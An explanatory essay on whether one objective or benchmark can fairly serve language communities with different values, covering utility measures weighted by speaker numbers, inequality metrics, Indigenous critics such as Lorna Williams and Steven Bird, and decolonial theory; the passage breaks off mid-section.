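# Can one objective fairly serve language communities with different values? The decolonial critique of universal design in language technology

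## What does it mean to give all language communities one objective?

Language technology is software that works on human language, such as keyboards, spelling checkers, translators, speech recognisers and chatbots. The field that develops it is called natural language processing, or NLP. Only a small number of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have such tools. The people who build and fund them have mostly treated this as a problem of supplying existing tools to the remaining languages. Critics, many of whom work with Indigenous peoples, doubt that the communities that speak those languages want the same tools or would judge them by the same standards.

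People from both sides met in Paris in December 2019, when UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, held a three-day conference with the European Language Resources Association and other partners. In the concept note, UNESCO's *Language Technologies for All (LT4All)* (2019), the organisers wrote that a lack of technology put languages in danger of "digital extinction", and that all language users should have access to the technology in their own language. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) reports a stronger claim in the invitation, that languages that missed the chance to adopt the technology "will be less and less used", while languages with machine translation would gain ground.

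Lorna Williams, of the Lil'wat First Nation in British Columbia, said in a keynote that university courses and curriculum guidelines followed the pattern of a colonising language. She said her people's task was to work out how to speak, teach and maintain their languages "from our ways, from our perspective, from our point of view".

Bird, a computational linguist who works in an Aboriginal community in northern Australia, opens his paper with this exchange and sets her words against two days of "tech-evangelism". He makes the opposition sharper than Williams did. Her paper for the conference, *Wa7 szum’in’stum’ ti nqweleutenlhkalha Technology Help and Hindrance in Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Williams, 2019), describes how her community designed its writing system around the typewriter. When the IBM Selectric arrived, they found someone to scrape letters off its type ball and add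 theirs, and they began to print schoolbooks. Computers ended this until two seventeen-year-olds, one in Ontario and one in Australia, worked out how to type the languages again. Keyboards then followed for every First Nations language in Canada.

Williams wrote that a new colonial era had begun, led by those who cover the world "with their vision of human connectivity". But she also hoped that technology could reach the 60,000 students in British Columbia who live away from their language homelands, and she asked the technology builders in the room to "work with us". Both remarks appear in extracts of her speech transcribed by a local website, The Wellness Almanac, in *Dr Lorna Wanosts’a7 Williams delivers the keynote speech in Paris* (2019).

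UNESCO has since moved some way towards her position. The consultation draft of its *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era* (2025) keeps universal access as an objective and adds that everyone involved should honour communities' decisions about technology and data. The American Translators Association reports that UNESCO later released the finished roadmap at a United Nations social summit. Universal access and respect for communities' decisions conflict when a community decides that it does not want a particular tool.

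### Objectives, utility functions and benchmarks

An objective is what a system's makers train or design it to achieve. It can be a quantity, such as how well the language model behind a chatbot predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Engineers train the model by adjusting it to improve these predictions. An objective can also be a goal in the ordinary sense, such as "translate between as many languages as possible".

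A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for someone. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who assigns 10 to two apples and 8 to one orange. The numbers show which option the shopper prefers and by how much. Another shopper may reverse them without being wrong.

A benchmark is a public test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset with some items set aside for testing, a metric, and a leaderboard that ranks the competing systems. For translation, the test items might be sentences and the right answers might be translations by professionals. The score is an average:

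$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the system, *x* a test item, *y* the answer the benchmark's makers consider correct, *n* the number of items, and *ℓ* the penalty for the distance between the system's answer and theirs. The arithmetic is the same in every language, but somebody has to choose the sentences, write the answers and decide which mistakes to penalize most, and those choices can make one group's idea of good work the standard for everybody. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites research to the effect that benchmarks are rarely impartial and that the assumptions behind them can have large effects on the results.

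Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the metric need not match the training objective. A model trained only to predict the next token may be tested on translation or law. Developers who want a high score then adjust their methods until the score rises, so in practice the benchmark becomes a second objective.

Benchmarks began as a way to decide who got research funding. By the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had spent years funding artificial intelligence research that promised a lot, and it wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. It began setting shared tasks and scoring the results on data that the researchers had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score.

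Ranking systems by accuracy alone affects what people build. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which an old, simple method gets 78% of answers right, a better one gets 81%, and a very large leading system gets 92%. A small, cheap model that got 85% could be just what many users need, but researchers have little reason to make it because it would not top the ranking.

Judging systems by one shared test has a serious defence. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' points but still argues that competition on leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances. He reports that the image recognition systems that ranked highest on one well-known test also ranked highest on others, even on a dataset that researchers had designed to be as different as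 possible. This is good evidence that a shared test can identify better methods, but it is weaker evidence about languages, because Hardt adds that the stability does not carry over to the multi-task tests researchers now use to rank language models.

### Four meanings of "one universal objective"

When someone proposes one objective for all languages, or attacks the idea, they may have any of four things in mind.

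One objective can mean building the same products for everyone. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) present a translation system from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. By their count, it raises the number of languages that models "understand sufficiently well" from about 200 to over 400, and it can produce usable or partly usable text in about 1,200. This is a large gain for speakers who want to read and write across languages. But the design relies on a community writing its language. Williams notes that some Indigenous peoples refuse to, because writing changes the language and the relationships around it, and Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization* cautions that not every community may choose to develop a script. Even an accurate text translator offers little to communities that choose not to write their language.

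Communities could have quite different tools and still be judged by the same measure of success. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. Of all the pairings of a dataset with a language, 56% used material translated from English and 36% used material written by native authors. Scores on a translated benchmark can be a poor guide to what speakers value. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' benchmark scores with human judgments of their answers. Scores on a benchmark written in Chinese had a correlation of 0.682 with Chinese speakers' judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For an English benchmark translated into Chinese, the correlations were 0.473 and 0.487.

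Builders with limited money also need a rule for weighing communities against each other, and they might apply the same rule everywhere. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) offers two options, counting every speaker equally or counting every language equally. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) allows mixtures of the two. The choice matters for languages such as Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers, and Igbo, in West Africa, which has about 31 million. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) found as many models for one as for the other on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them, and calls the disparity stark. It is stark if every speaker counts equally, because Igbo should then weigh 155 times as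 much as Breton, but if every language counts equally, there is no disparity.

Finally, a universal objective can mean giving a chatbot the same moral values in every language. Developers shape a chatbot's answers partly through a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. Using the same scores for every language can carry one set of values into all of them. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also better match its speakers' opinions, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine a survey of random people on topics such as family, religion and politics, and compared the share of imagined answers in favour with the share in the World Values Survey, which polls representative samples in 92 countries. Google's Gemma models matched speakers'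 opinions more closely in the languages they handled better, but OpenAI's models did not show this pattern outside English. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about any current chatbot, but they show that fluency does not guarantee local values.

A person may accept one of these four and reject another. Williams welcomed keyboards for every First Nations language in Canada, which are much the same product for everyone, but objected to teaching guidelines that followed a colonial pattern. A health ministry could reasonably want one safety test for medical translation, because a wrong dose is an error in any language, without wanting a chatbot with one view of marriage. Somebody who thinks every language should count equally might therefore oppose identical products and prefer to give each community the same sum to spend as it likes.

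Arguments on the subject often shift between these meanings of "one objective". Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, urge researchers to question the "utility functions" of NLP projects, and in the next sentence warn, following Bird, that assuming all communities want the same technologies disempowers local people. The first point is about what counts as success and the second is about products, so an answer to one may not answer the other.

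### Languages, communities and values

Developers sort their data by language, but the claim to fair treatment belongs to communities. Several communities can share a language, and members of the same community can hold different values.

Portuguese is an official language in several countries, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that survey answers from Portugal and Brazil follow distinct patterns. A developer who wants a chatbot to reflect "the values of Portuguese speakers" has to favour one country or blend the two into a set of values that may match neither country's.

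In Luxembourg, by contrast, one community uses several languages. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) explains that the country has three official languages, Luxembourgish, French and German, but its institutions allow only French for law. A benchmark of legal drafting in Luxembourgish would measure a skill with little use there, and a poor score would not show that Luxembourgers lack legal tools. According to Bird, many Indigenous communities also use different languages for different purposes. They pass on local knowledge in an oral vernacular, a language they mainly speak and use among themselves. For jobs, schooling and health care, they use a contact language, often a local variety of a national or world language.

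Members of a community also disagree with one another. Bird writes that "no community speaks with a single voice", and an outsider who builds relationships in one can unintentionally side with a particular clan or gatekeeper. Rystrøm and colleagues define a culture partly by the spread of opinion within it. Some Danes oppose abortion, but the subject divides Denmark far less than it divides the United States.

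These differences are easy to exaggerate. Among the countries that Rystrøm and colleagues studied, the correlations between countries' answers were all positive, and most lay between 0.7 and 0.95. Those countries, at least, may therefore agree on much of what a chatbot needs to get right. National samples reveal much less about a people as small as the Lil'wat.

Someone has to choose the objective, and it is seldom the people who will live with it. Occhini and colleagues observe that companies and institutions decide from the top which languages to serve, and developers' own tastes play a part. In May 2013 Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, an invented language from a television series, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo had none.

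Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone, because each user has a different utility function. They propose publishing more facts about each model so that users can rank the models themselves. They also accept that one utility function can represent a group whose members share a goal and agree on many points. Their users, however, are practitioners who choose among existing models. Speakers of a small language often have one system or none, and they had no part in setting its makers' goal.

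When is a shared objective fair to people who did not choose it? This has to be asked separately for products, measures, weights and moral values, and the answer depends partly on what "fair" means. A company might pick a goal without asking the people it affects, who might later find that it suits them well. Someone who judges fairness by results would call this fair, but someone who believes that outsiders owe people a say would still call it unfair.

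## How is one measure of usefulness applied to every language, and what does it leave out?

Comparing technology across thousands of languages requires a number for each language and a rule for combining the numbers. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig proposed both in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (preprint 2021; published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2022).

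### The formula

The calculation begins with a test score. The utility *u* of a technology in language *l* is its performance in that language divided by the best performance possible:

$$u_l = \frac{\text{performance}_l}{\text{best possible performance}}$$

A system that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly has a utility of 0.6. Unlike the shopper's numbers for apples and oranges, this utility comes from a test rather than anyone's preferences. Low utilities can mislead, because on questions with four options, a system that understood nothing of the language could still get about 0.25 by guessing at random.

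For some tasks, nobody knows what a perfect score would be, so Blasi and colleagues divide scores by the best one reported for any language. For translation, this was 70 on BLEU, which measures how far a machine's wording overlaps with a human translator's. That score came from translation between Serbian and Croatian, which are very closely related. Translation between English and Yoruba might never reach 70, however useful it became.

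The next quantity is demand, meaning each language's share of the world's need for the technology:

$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l' \in L} n_{l'}^{\tau}}$$

Here *n* is the number of speakers and *L* is the set of all languages. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 1. The exponent τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1. When τ is 1, a language's share is proportional to its number of speakers. When τ is 0, every language has the same share, because any number raised to the power 0 is 1.

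Multiplying each language's utility by its demand and adding up the results gives the score for the world:

$$M_\tau = \sum_{l \in L} d_l^{(\tau)} \cdot u_l$$

*M* is 0 if nobody benefits from the technology and 1 if every language has a perfect version of it.

A world with three invented languages shows how much depends on τ.

| Language | Speakers | Utility | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.5 | Weight at τ = 0 |
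|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.9900 | 0.901 | 0.333 |
| Middling | 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 0.0099 | 0.090 | 0.333 |
| Small | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.333 |
| **Score *M*** | | | **0.895** | **0.848** | **0.467** |

For the same systems, a funder who saw 0.895 might think the work was nearly finished, and one who saw 0.467 might think it was less than half done. The two would also spend their money differently, because perfect technology for the small language would add 0.3 to *M* at τ = 0 but only about 0.00009 at τ = 1. At τ = 1, that is slightly less than raising the large language from 0.9 to 0.9001 would add.

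Which τ is right is a moral question that no fact about languages can settle. Under the formula, a speaker of the small language counts as much as a speaker of the large one when τ is 1, 100 times as much when τ is 0.5, and 10,000 times as much when τ is 0. One reason to choose 1 is the belief that a person's need for medical information does not depend on how many others share her language, while a reason to choose 0 is the belief that each people, whatever its size, has an equal claim to live in its own language.

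Blasi and colleagues show how priorities change with the value but do not recommend one. High values favour Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current tools already serve fairly well. Intermediate values favour languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and values near 0 favour those of small communities, such as Warlpiri in Australia. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a leaderboard designed to reward work on neglected languages, uses 0.4 for its ranking and explains this choice only as a balance between speakers and languages. In the example, a value of 0.4 would give a score of 0.816, and each speaker of the small language would count about 250 times as much as a speaker of the large one.

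### What researchers have measured

When Blasi and colleagues gathered the published results in 2021, speech synthesis, which turns text into spoken audio, covered the most languages. One study had results for more than 630, but for most of them the quality was about half that of the best English system. Question answering had results in 17 languages. Translation from English scored 0.25 when languages were weighted by their number of speakers (τ = 1) and about 0.005 when all languages were weighted equally (τ = 0).

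They also counted research papers and found that the size of the economy behind a language predicted the number of papers about it better than its number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not get more citations, so researchers had little professional reason to widen their coverage.

Coverage has since grown a great deal. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models' question answering on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, with most questions taken from exams in the countries concerned. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score, 79.7%. This average weights the 91 languages equally, as τ = 0 would, but excludes all other languages.

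Another model beat the overall winner in 36 of the 91 languages. Only eight of these differences were statistically significant, and the models ranked in much the same order across languages. A shared score therefore shows fairly well which models are strong, but it is less reliable for deciding which one a particular community should pick.

The kind of knowledge mattered more. The four leading commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on facts that appear mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional cooking, than on widely documented facts about a region. On some questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either English or the local language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest share of these. In *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, the best model that anyone can download averaged 88.1%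 in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa.

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents a speech recognition system that covers more than 1,600 languages. Machine translation covers a similar number, but testing has not kept up. Alastruey and colleagues had to use the Bible to test Meta's translator from English into 1,560 languages, and the test collection they wrote from scratch covers only 275. They call evaluation "a major bottleneck", because a system can produce text that looks fluent but is unintelligible or in another language. A good score on scripture would not show that a system could translate a clinic's instructions.

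The number of languages a speech synthesiser covers can be a poor guide to how well it works in them. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) compared six speech synthesis options on 48 phrases in 22 languages by running the synthetic speech through a speech recogniser and counting the wrong characters. ToucanTTS, which covers 7,233 languages, did not come first in any of the 22. The overall winner belongs to Scicom, which ran the comparison, but ToucanTTS also did much worse than a rival that covers 646 languages and does not belong to Scicom.

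A deeper difficulty with adding up such scores is that they may not be comparable across languages. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) evaluates synthetic speech in 37 languages, partly with a program that estimates how natural the speech sounds. The program was trained mostly on English recordings, so the researchers used its scores only to rank systems within one language. *M*, however, combines scores across languages. If 0.6 in Yoruba and 0.6 in Thai do not represent the same quality, it is unclear what their weighted sum measures.

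### Equality between languages

*M* can rise while the gap between languages widens, for instance when the best-served language improves and the others stay where they were. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed to measure the gap with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It adds up the gaps between each language's performance and every other's, then scales the total by the number of languages and their average performance. For *n* languages with performances *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and an average of *ȳ*, it is:

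$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\,\bar{y}} \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|y_j - y_k\right|$$

*G* is 0 when systems perform equally well in all languages, and it approaches 1 when only one of many languages has a working system. The three invented languages have a *G* of 0.38.

The coefficient falls when a weak language's score rises and a strong one's drops, and also when every language improves by the same amount. But it doesn't measure how high the scores are overall. If every score in the example halved, *G* would stay at 0.38. If all three languages dropped to 0.1, *G* would fall to 0, which is perfect equality. Khanuja and colleagues therefore report it beside *M*, together with a score for a model's speed and memory use, because many speakers have only cheap devices.

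They applied these measures to 22 official languages of India and to English. Averaged over four tasks, even the best models had a *G* of about 0.76. They compare this with estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income. *G* hardly changed from one model to another, and they conclude that no model had yet dealt with the disparity.

However, the *G* for question answering seems to reflect mostly missing tests, since only four of the 23 languages had one. A model that did equally well in those four and scored 0 in the other 19 would have a *G* of 1 − 4/23, or 0.83, which is what the paper reports for every model it compares on this task. Improving a model could not add the missing tests. Khanuja and colleagues do call for test sets in every language, which is the conclusion their numbers best support.

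Song and colleagues openly adopt the same convention of scoring a language 0 if it has no test. This led GlobalBench in 2023 to list Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic as the most under-served languages for translation, because nobody had submitted results for them. Yet Blasi and colleagues had already found 16 studies of translation from Mandarin into English.

GlobalBench ranks contributions by how much they raise *M*. Because an untested language scores 0, a researcher who supplies its first test gets credit for the whole rise. This gives researchers a sensible incentive, but it makes the score a poor description of the language technology that speakers have.

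### What no value of τ can express

For any value of τ, demand in the formula depends only on the number of speakers. Suppose the 10,000 speakers of the small language decide they do not want a translator and ask the developer to withdraw it. Their utility drops from 0.1 to 0, and at τ = 0 the world's score drops from 0.467 to 0.433. The formula does not distinguish a community that has declined a tool from one that is still waiting for it, so a developer who respects the speakers' decision scores lower than one who ignores it. A different τ would change the size of this penalty but could not remove it, because every language with speakers has some demand under the formula.

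Blasi and colleagues also used trade to estimate the demand for translation. Azerbaijan gets 16.8% of its imports from Russia, so Russian would account for 16.8% of the demand for translation into Azerbaijani. This is a reasonable guess for business correspondence, but nobody has checked it with the speakers either.

They acknowledge several of these limits. They write that people may benefit differently from the same performance, and that a better test score does not guarantee a more useful tool. They also admit that they oversimplify by assuming every language has a standard version that all its speakers understand and accept. In one of their own cases, question answering was about 10% less useful to speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya. They do not claim to assess what each group needs, which they say takes in-depth study. Song and colleagues add that their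 demand figures cannot show that speakers of different languages want different tools.

For the question of a shared objective, the most important omission is that communities value tasks differently. Researchers calculate *M* for one task at a time, and τ weighs languages against each other, not tasks. In an example with invented numbers, System X scores 0.9 on translation and 0.2 on searching oral archives, such as recordings of elders, while System Y scores 0.5 and 0.8.

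One community trades and studies in several languages, so it gives translation a weight of 0.8 and archive search a weight of 0.2. It values X at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and Y at 0.56. A second community already speaks a contact language well and worries about losing what its elders know, so it gives translation a weight of 0.1 and archive search a weight of 0.9. It values X at 0.27 and Y at 0.77.

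The communities agree about how well each system performs on each task, but they rank the systems in opposite orders. X is better for any community that gives translation a weight above 0.6, and Y is better for the rest. If researchers have a test for translation but none for searching oral archives, translation in effect has a weight of 1, and X looks better for every community.

Giving both communities the same product would also serve them less well on average than giving each the system it prefers. If their numbers are comparable and the communities count equally, the average is 0.515 with X, 0.665 with Y, and 0.765 when each community has its preferred system. Real preferences may differ much less than these. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest letting people set such weights on a page that reorders the models whenever a user changes the importance of a measure. This would help both communities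 in the illustration, but only if someone had measured archive search.

*M* avoids one fault that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky find in leaderboards, where a gain in accuracy helps a model only if it moves the model past a rival. *M* rises with any gain in any language. But like leaderboards, *M* leaves out the cost of running a system. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a model can top a ranking and be worth nothing to someone who cannot afford to run it.

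Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also consider estimating a group's utility function from outside. Researchers could ask what people would pay for a faster or more accurate model. This would be a bad way to compare rich and poor communities, since people with little money may offer little for a tool they badly need. Researchers could also infer what people value from the models they use, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that users may choose without full information.

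Observed use is even weaker evidence for small languages. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares how often people wrote to a chatbot in each language with how well models perform in it. Most languages in which models scored below about 65 on a standard test were used less than a hundredth as much as English, even Arabic. Above that score, use was higher and generally rose with performance. African languages were almost absent. This is a correlation, and developers may also work hardest on the languages that customers already use. But the pattern is consistent with people not using a tool that works badly in their language. If so, low use is little evidence of whether they would want a good one.

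Rankings based on users' votes have the same problem. On Arena, people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a published Arena dataset and found that 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Such a ranking mainly reflects the preferences of people who write in English.

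### Criteria that start from a community's goals

Bird proposes judging language technology by different questions. He complains that the field tests the parts of its systems, for example by measuring a speech recogniser's error rate, but does not systematically test its larger claim that technology improves an endangered language's chances of survival. That claim appeared in the invitation to the Paris conference.

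He begins with local agency. An evaluator would ask how much of the funding goes to Indigenous participants, which products reach the community, whether local people can maintain and extend them after the project ends, and how the participants rate the work.

He also asks whether a tool gives the local language a distinct function. If an app only lets people do in the local language what they already do in the dominant one, they can easily switch back to the dominant one. A tool that helps children record and replay their grandparents' knowledge of the land might give the local language a use that English does not have.

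Another criterion, drawn from the economist Amartya Sen, is whether technology expands people's capability to lead lives they have reason to value. Bird argues that many Indigenous people care more about the connections, identity and wellbeing that a language brings than about individual fluency. A learning app could therefore succeed by bringing generations together even if its users' test scores barely improved.

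Bird recommends realist evaluation, a method from social research, for finding out how a project produces such results. The evaluator forms a theory of what a programme offers, how people respond and which circumstances matter, then tests it. For a dictionary app, the evaluator might investigate why families in one settlement use it every week while those in the next have deleted it. Bird thinks this is more useful than a pass or fail because it explains who benefits and why.

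Some of these criteria are as easy to measure as accuracy. An auditor can calculate what share of a budget went to local people, or check whether an app still runs after three years. But Bird does not apply his criteria to a finished project, and they do not produce a number that a funder could use to compare 500 proposals. Somebody also has to find out what the community wants, and its members may disagree.

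For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on O'ahu, Hawai'i. Public schools in Hawai'i have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and 15 of the 22 teachers already used AI in their work. The researchers showed the teachers chatbot answers and asked what tools would help them find faults.

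Examples included an arithmetic puzzle about picking pineapples, a crop with a painful colonial history in the islands, and an account of Captain Cook that left out the harm he did. A teacher recalled that ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about Maui, which mattered because the state's standards require pupils to learn such stories.

The teachers sketched tools that would show whose perspectives an answer included or left out, and tools that would flag problems for pupils to discuss. In one workshop, they asked for a way to trace the genealogy of a source. They explained that practitioners interpret the same proverb differently, so before trusting an interpretation, the teachers would want to know who wrote it and who taught that person.

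A benchmark cannot easily accommodate the kind of knowledge the Hawaiian teachers described, which has several legitimate versions, each passed down through a line of teachers. Benchmark makers have to supply a correct answer to every question, and even the INCLUDE-2.0 questions about the most local kinds of knowledge have one fixed answer each. A model could score well on a quiz about proverbs and still fail the teachers' test by giving an interpretation that no teacher had passed down.

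The study is small, and it produced a design for a browser extension, not a working tool shown to improve teaching. Two of the nine researchers are of Native Hawaiian descent, and most of the others came from outside Hawai'i. The teachers also disagreed with each other. Most found the pineapple puzzle offensive, but some saw no bias in it. In one workshop they wanted state education officials to oversee the tool, in another they wanted no government involvement, and in a third they preferred to leave oversight to each school. Asking a community for its own criteria may therefore produce several sets.

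### Can anyone see neglect without a common measure?

Supporters of common measures reply that no one will pay to end neglect they cannot see. Song and colleagues cite a saying they attribute to the management writer Peter Drucker, "what you cannot measure, you cannot improve". Blasi and colleagues argue more modestly that standard measures help many separate organisations coordinate and decide where money should go.

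Findings in this field support the use of a common measure. A community's own test, however well it suits local goals, cannot show that another community receives far more research. Researchers needed a common measure to show that a community's wealth predicts how much research it receives better than its population does. They needed a common set of questions to show that gaps in models' knowledge are concentrated in countries such as Ghana and Nigeria. When Song and colleagues added results from a project on African languages to GlobalBench, the score that counts every language equally rose markedly, which gave the project's contributors visible credit.

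This is a strong case for using common measures to find neglect, but a much weaker one for using them as the goal. A low score gives a funder a reason to visit a community and ask what it needs. A funder who goes straight to raising the score is assuming that the community needs what the score measures.

Researchers could ask each community whether it wants a given tool and how much weight it gives to each task, then use the answers in the formula instead of demand inferred from population. If the small language's speakers declined a translator, their demand for it would be 0, and at τ = 0 the score would be 0.65, the average of the other two languages. A developer who withdrew the tool would no longer be penalized. The measure could still show that the middling language had poor technology that its speakers wanted to improve.

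Somebody would have to ask thousands of communities whether they want a tool, and ask again as the tools improved. Funders might also treat silence as refusal. A company that saw almost no African languages in its chatbot's records could enter a demand of 0 for all of them, and the statistics would no longer show the neglect. It is safer to keep assuming that a community wants a tool until it has had a real chance to answer. Under that rule, Blasi and colleagues' assumption is a reasonable starting point, but a developer cannot rely on it once they know a community has said no.

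## Why do decolonial critics say that universal design imposes one set of values?

A developer can withdraw a translator that a community has declined, but decolonial critics think the trouble starts earlier, when builders assume that every community wants the same things from technology. They argue that these builders impose their own values on everyone else and, often without any ill will, continue something that colonial governments began. They call what continues coloniality, a term from Latin American social theory.

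### Coloniality and universal knowledge

In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, the Peruvian sociologist Quijano (2007) observed that most colonies had become independent but the old hierarchy remained. The people the world economy exploited most still belonged mainly to the groups that colonisers had classed as lower races. Quijano used "colonialism" for formal rule by a foreign power and "coloniality" for the hierarchy that outlived it.

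Quijano thought the hierarchy extended to knowledge. The colonisers first suppressed conquered peoples' own ways of producing and expressing knowledge. They withheld European learning for a time, then taught parts of it to a few people they wanted to draw into their institutions. By then European culture had become what he called "seductive" because it gave access to power, and people who had once resisted it began to want it. On this account, a people can adopt foreign standards willingly and still be under colonial influence.

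Quijano also objected to how European thinkers divided the world into those who know and those whom they study. He noted that Western anthropologists hardly ever studied Western societies, except in parodies. He argued that Europeans had mistaken one people's outlook for reason itself, and so imposed "a provincialism as universalism". Mignolo, in *Coloniality*, describes coloniality as "the darker side of modernity", because he thinks colonial domination helped to make the modern world and was not just an unfortunate side effect.

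Grosfoguel (2012), in *Decolonizing Western Uni-versalisms*, distinguishes two claims to universality. The first is that a statement holds at all times and in all places. The second is that the speaker speaks from no particular place, as if he had no body, language or position of power. The Colombian philosopher Santiago Castro-Gómez calls this second claim the "zero-point", a point of view that hides that it is a point of view. Grosfoguel argues that Descartes made both claims and that later philosophers questioned only the first. Marx, for example, traced ideas to social classes, but then based a plan for all humanity on the standpoint of European workers.

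A benchmark score is somewhat like the zero-point, a view that claims to come from nowhere in particular, because readers can't tell from the number whose choices shaped it. But identifying who made those choices does not refute the standard, since a test written in California may still measure something that matters in Kinshasa.

### From social theory to language technology

Paul Dourish and Scott Mainwaring applied the critique in 2012 to ubiquitous computing, which means building computers into everyday objects and places. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) summarises their argument that engineers design systems for Western settings and then deploy them worldwide with little attention to local history, infrastructure or authority over knowledge. Bird draws on their work for two examples closer to language, the archive and the promise of universal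 access to knowledge, which he regards as colonial inheritances.

In 2020 Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac extended the critique to artificial intelligence. They looked for ways AI systems exploit people, dispossess them, or impose a dominant way of knowing. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies* adds that speech recognition is an especially acute case, because colonial governments ruled partly through language.

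In *Primum Non Nocere*, Schwartz (2022) collected 9,602 abstracts from the leading conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for NLP, and found that 83% named no language. Eleven mentioned an Indigenous language of North America, two mentioned one from Australia, and none mentioned one from South America. Schwartz assumes that nearly all the abstracts that named no language concern English, and he considers this omission an exercise of power because it makes English the norm. The 83% figure probably overstates how often researchers leave the language unnamed, since a paper can name it in the main text. The figure is also more direct evidence of neglect than of a clash of values.

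He asks the association to adopt four obligations. Researchers should learn the history of colonisation, do work that the community recognises as beneficial, answer to its governing bodies, and do no harm. He compares answering to an Indigenous government with answering to a funding agency, which researchers already do routinely.

Held, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, asked who takes part at each stage of language technology, from making datasets to releasing products. South American institutions produced about 2.1% of the sampled dataset papers and 0.3% of the model papers. African institutions produced 0.5% and 0.3%, although the two regions together have 16.4% of the world's internet users. None of the 97 papers about deployed systems came from South America, Africa or the Middle East. This sample is small, and companies in those regions may release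 products without publishing papers.

Held and colleagues conclude that inequality along colonial lines grows as the field builds on its own work. The figures for South America fit this conclusion well. China's fit less well, because its share rose from 3.5% of the dataset papers to 29.4% of the modelling papers. Money and computing power may explain as much of the pattern as colonial history does, though in many countries that history helps explain who has the money.

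For researchers who want to act on the critique, Cooper and colleagues draw three strategies from the earlier literature:

- **Ask whose interests a project serves.** Held and colleagues give a telling case. Research on the languages of the Soviet Union, and later of the Middle East, surged when the United States was in conflict with those regions, with no proportional rise in researchers based there.
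- **Question whether the project's values are universal.** This includes its methods and its utility function. A team that scores itself by the number of languages covered, for instance, has decided that coverage is good before asking any speakers.
- **Examine power within the project.** A researcher might ask who can stop the work, who owns the recordings, and whose careers benefit.

The strategies do not come from Cooper and colleagues' 17 interviews, so they state a position that still needs an argument behind it.

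### The argument in four steps

No single critic sets the argument out in this form, but most of them rely on something close to it:

1. Language tools embody a view of what language is for.
2. Communities differ about what language is for.
3. When builders assume that everyone shares one view, outsiders decide for the communities that do not share it.
4. Where governments have suppressed a community's language, deciding for the community in this way wrongs it, and is more than a mistake about what it wants.

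If all four are true, universal design imposes one set of values on communities that have a special claim to be free of it.

### Views of language built into tools

Bird uses three phrases from his own field to support the claim that tools embody a view of language. One is "zero resource", which researchers apply to a language when they have only recordings, or recordings with translations. He cites a speech scientist who asked a linguist for audio and translations but did not want the linguist's dictionary, transcriptions or knowledge of the language. Bird replies that there is always a word list and a known language family, and that there may be speakers and linguists to ask, so a researcher who starts from nothing has chosen to. There can be a good scientific reason for that choice, such as finding out whether a machine can learn a language as an infant does, but this does little for the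 speakers.

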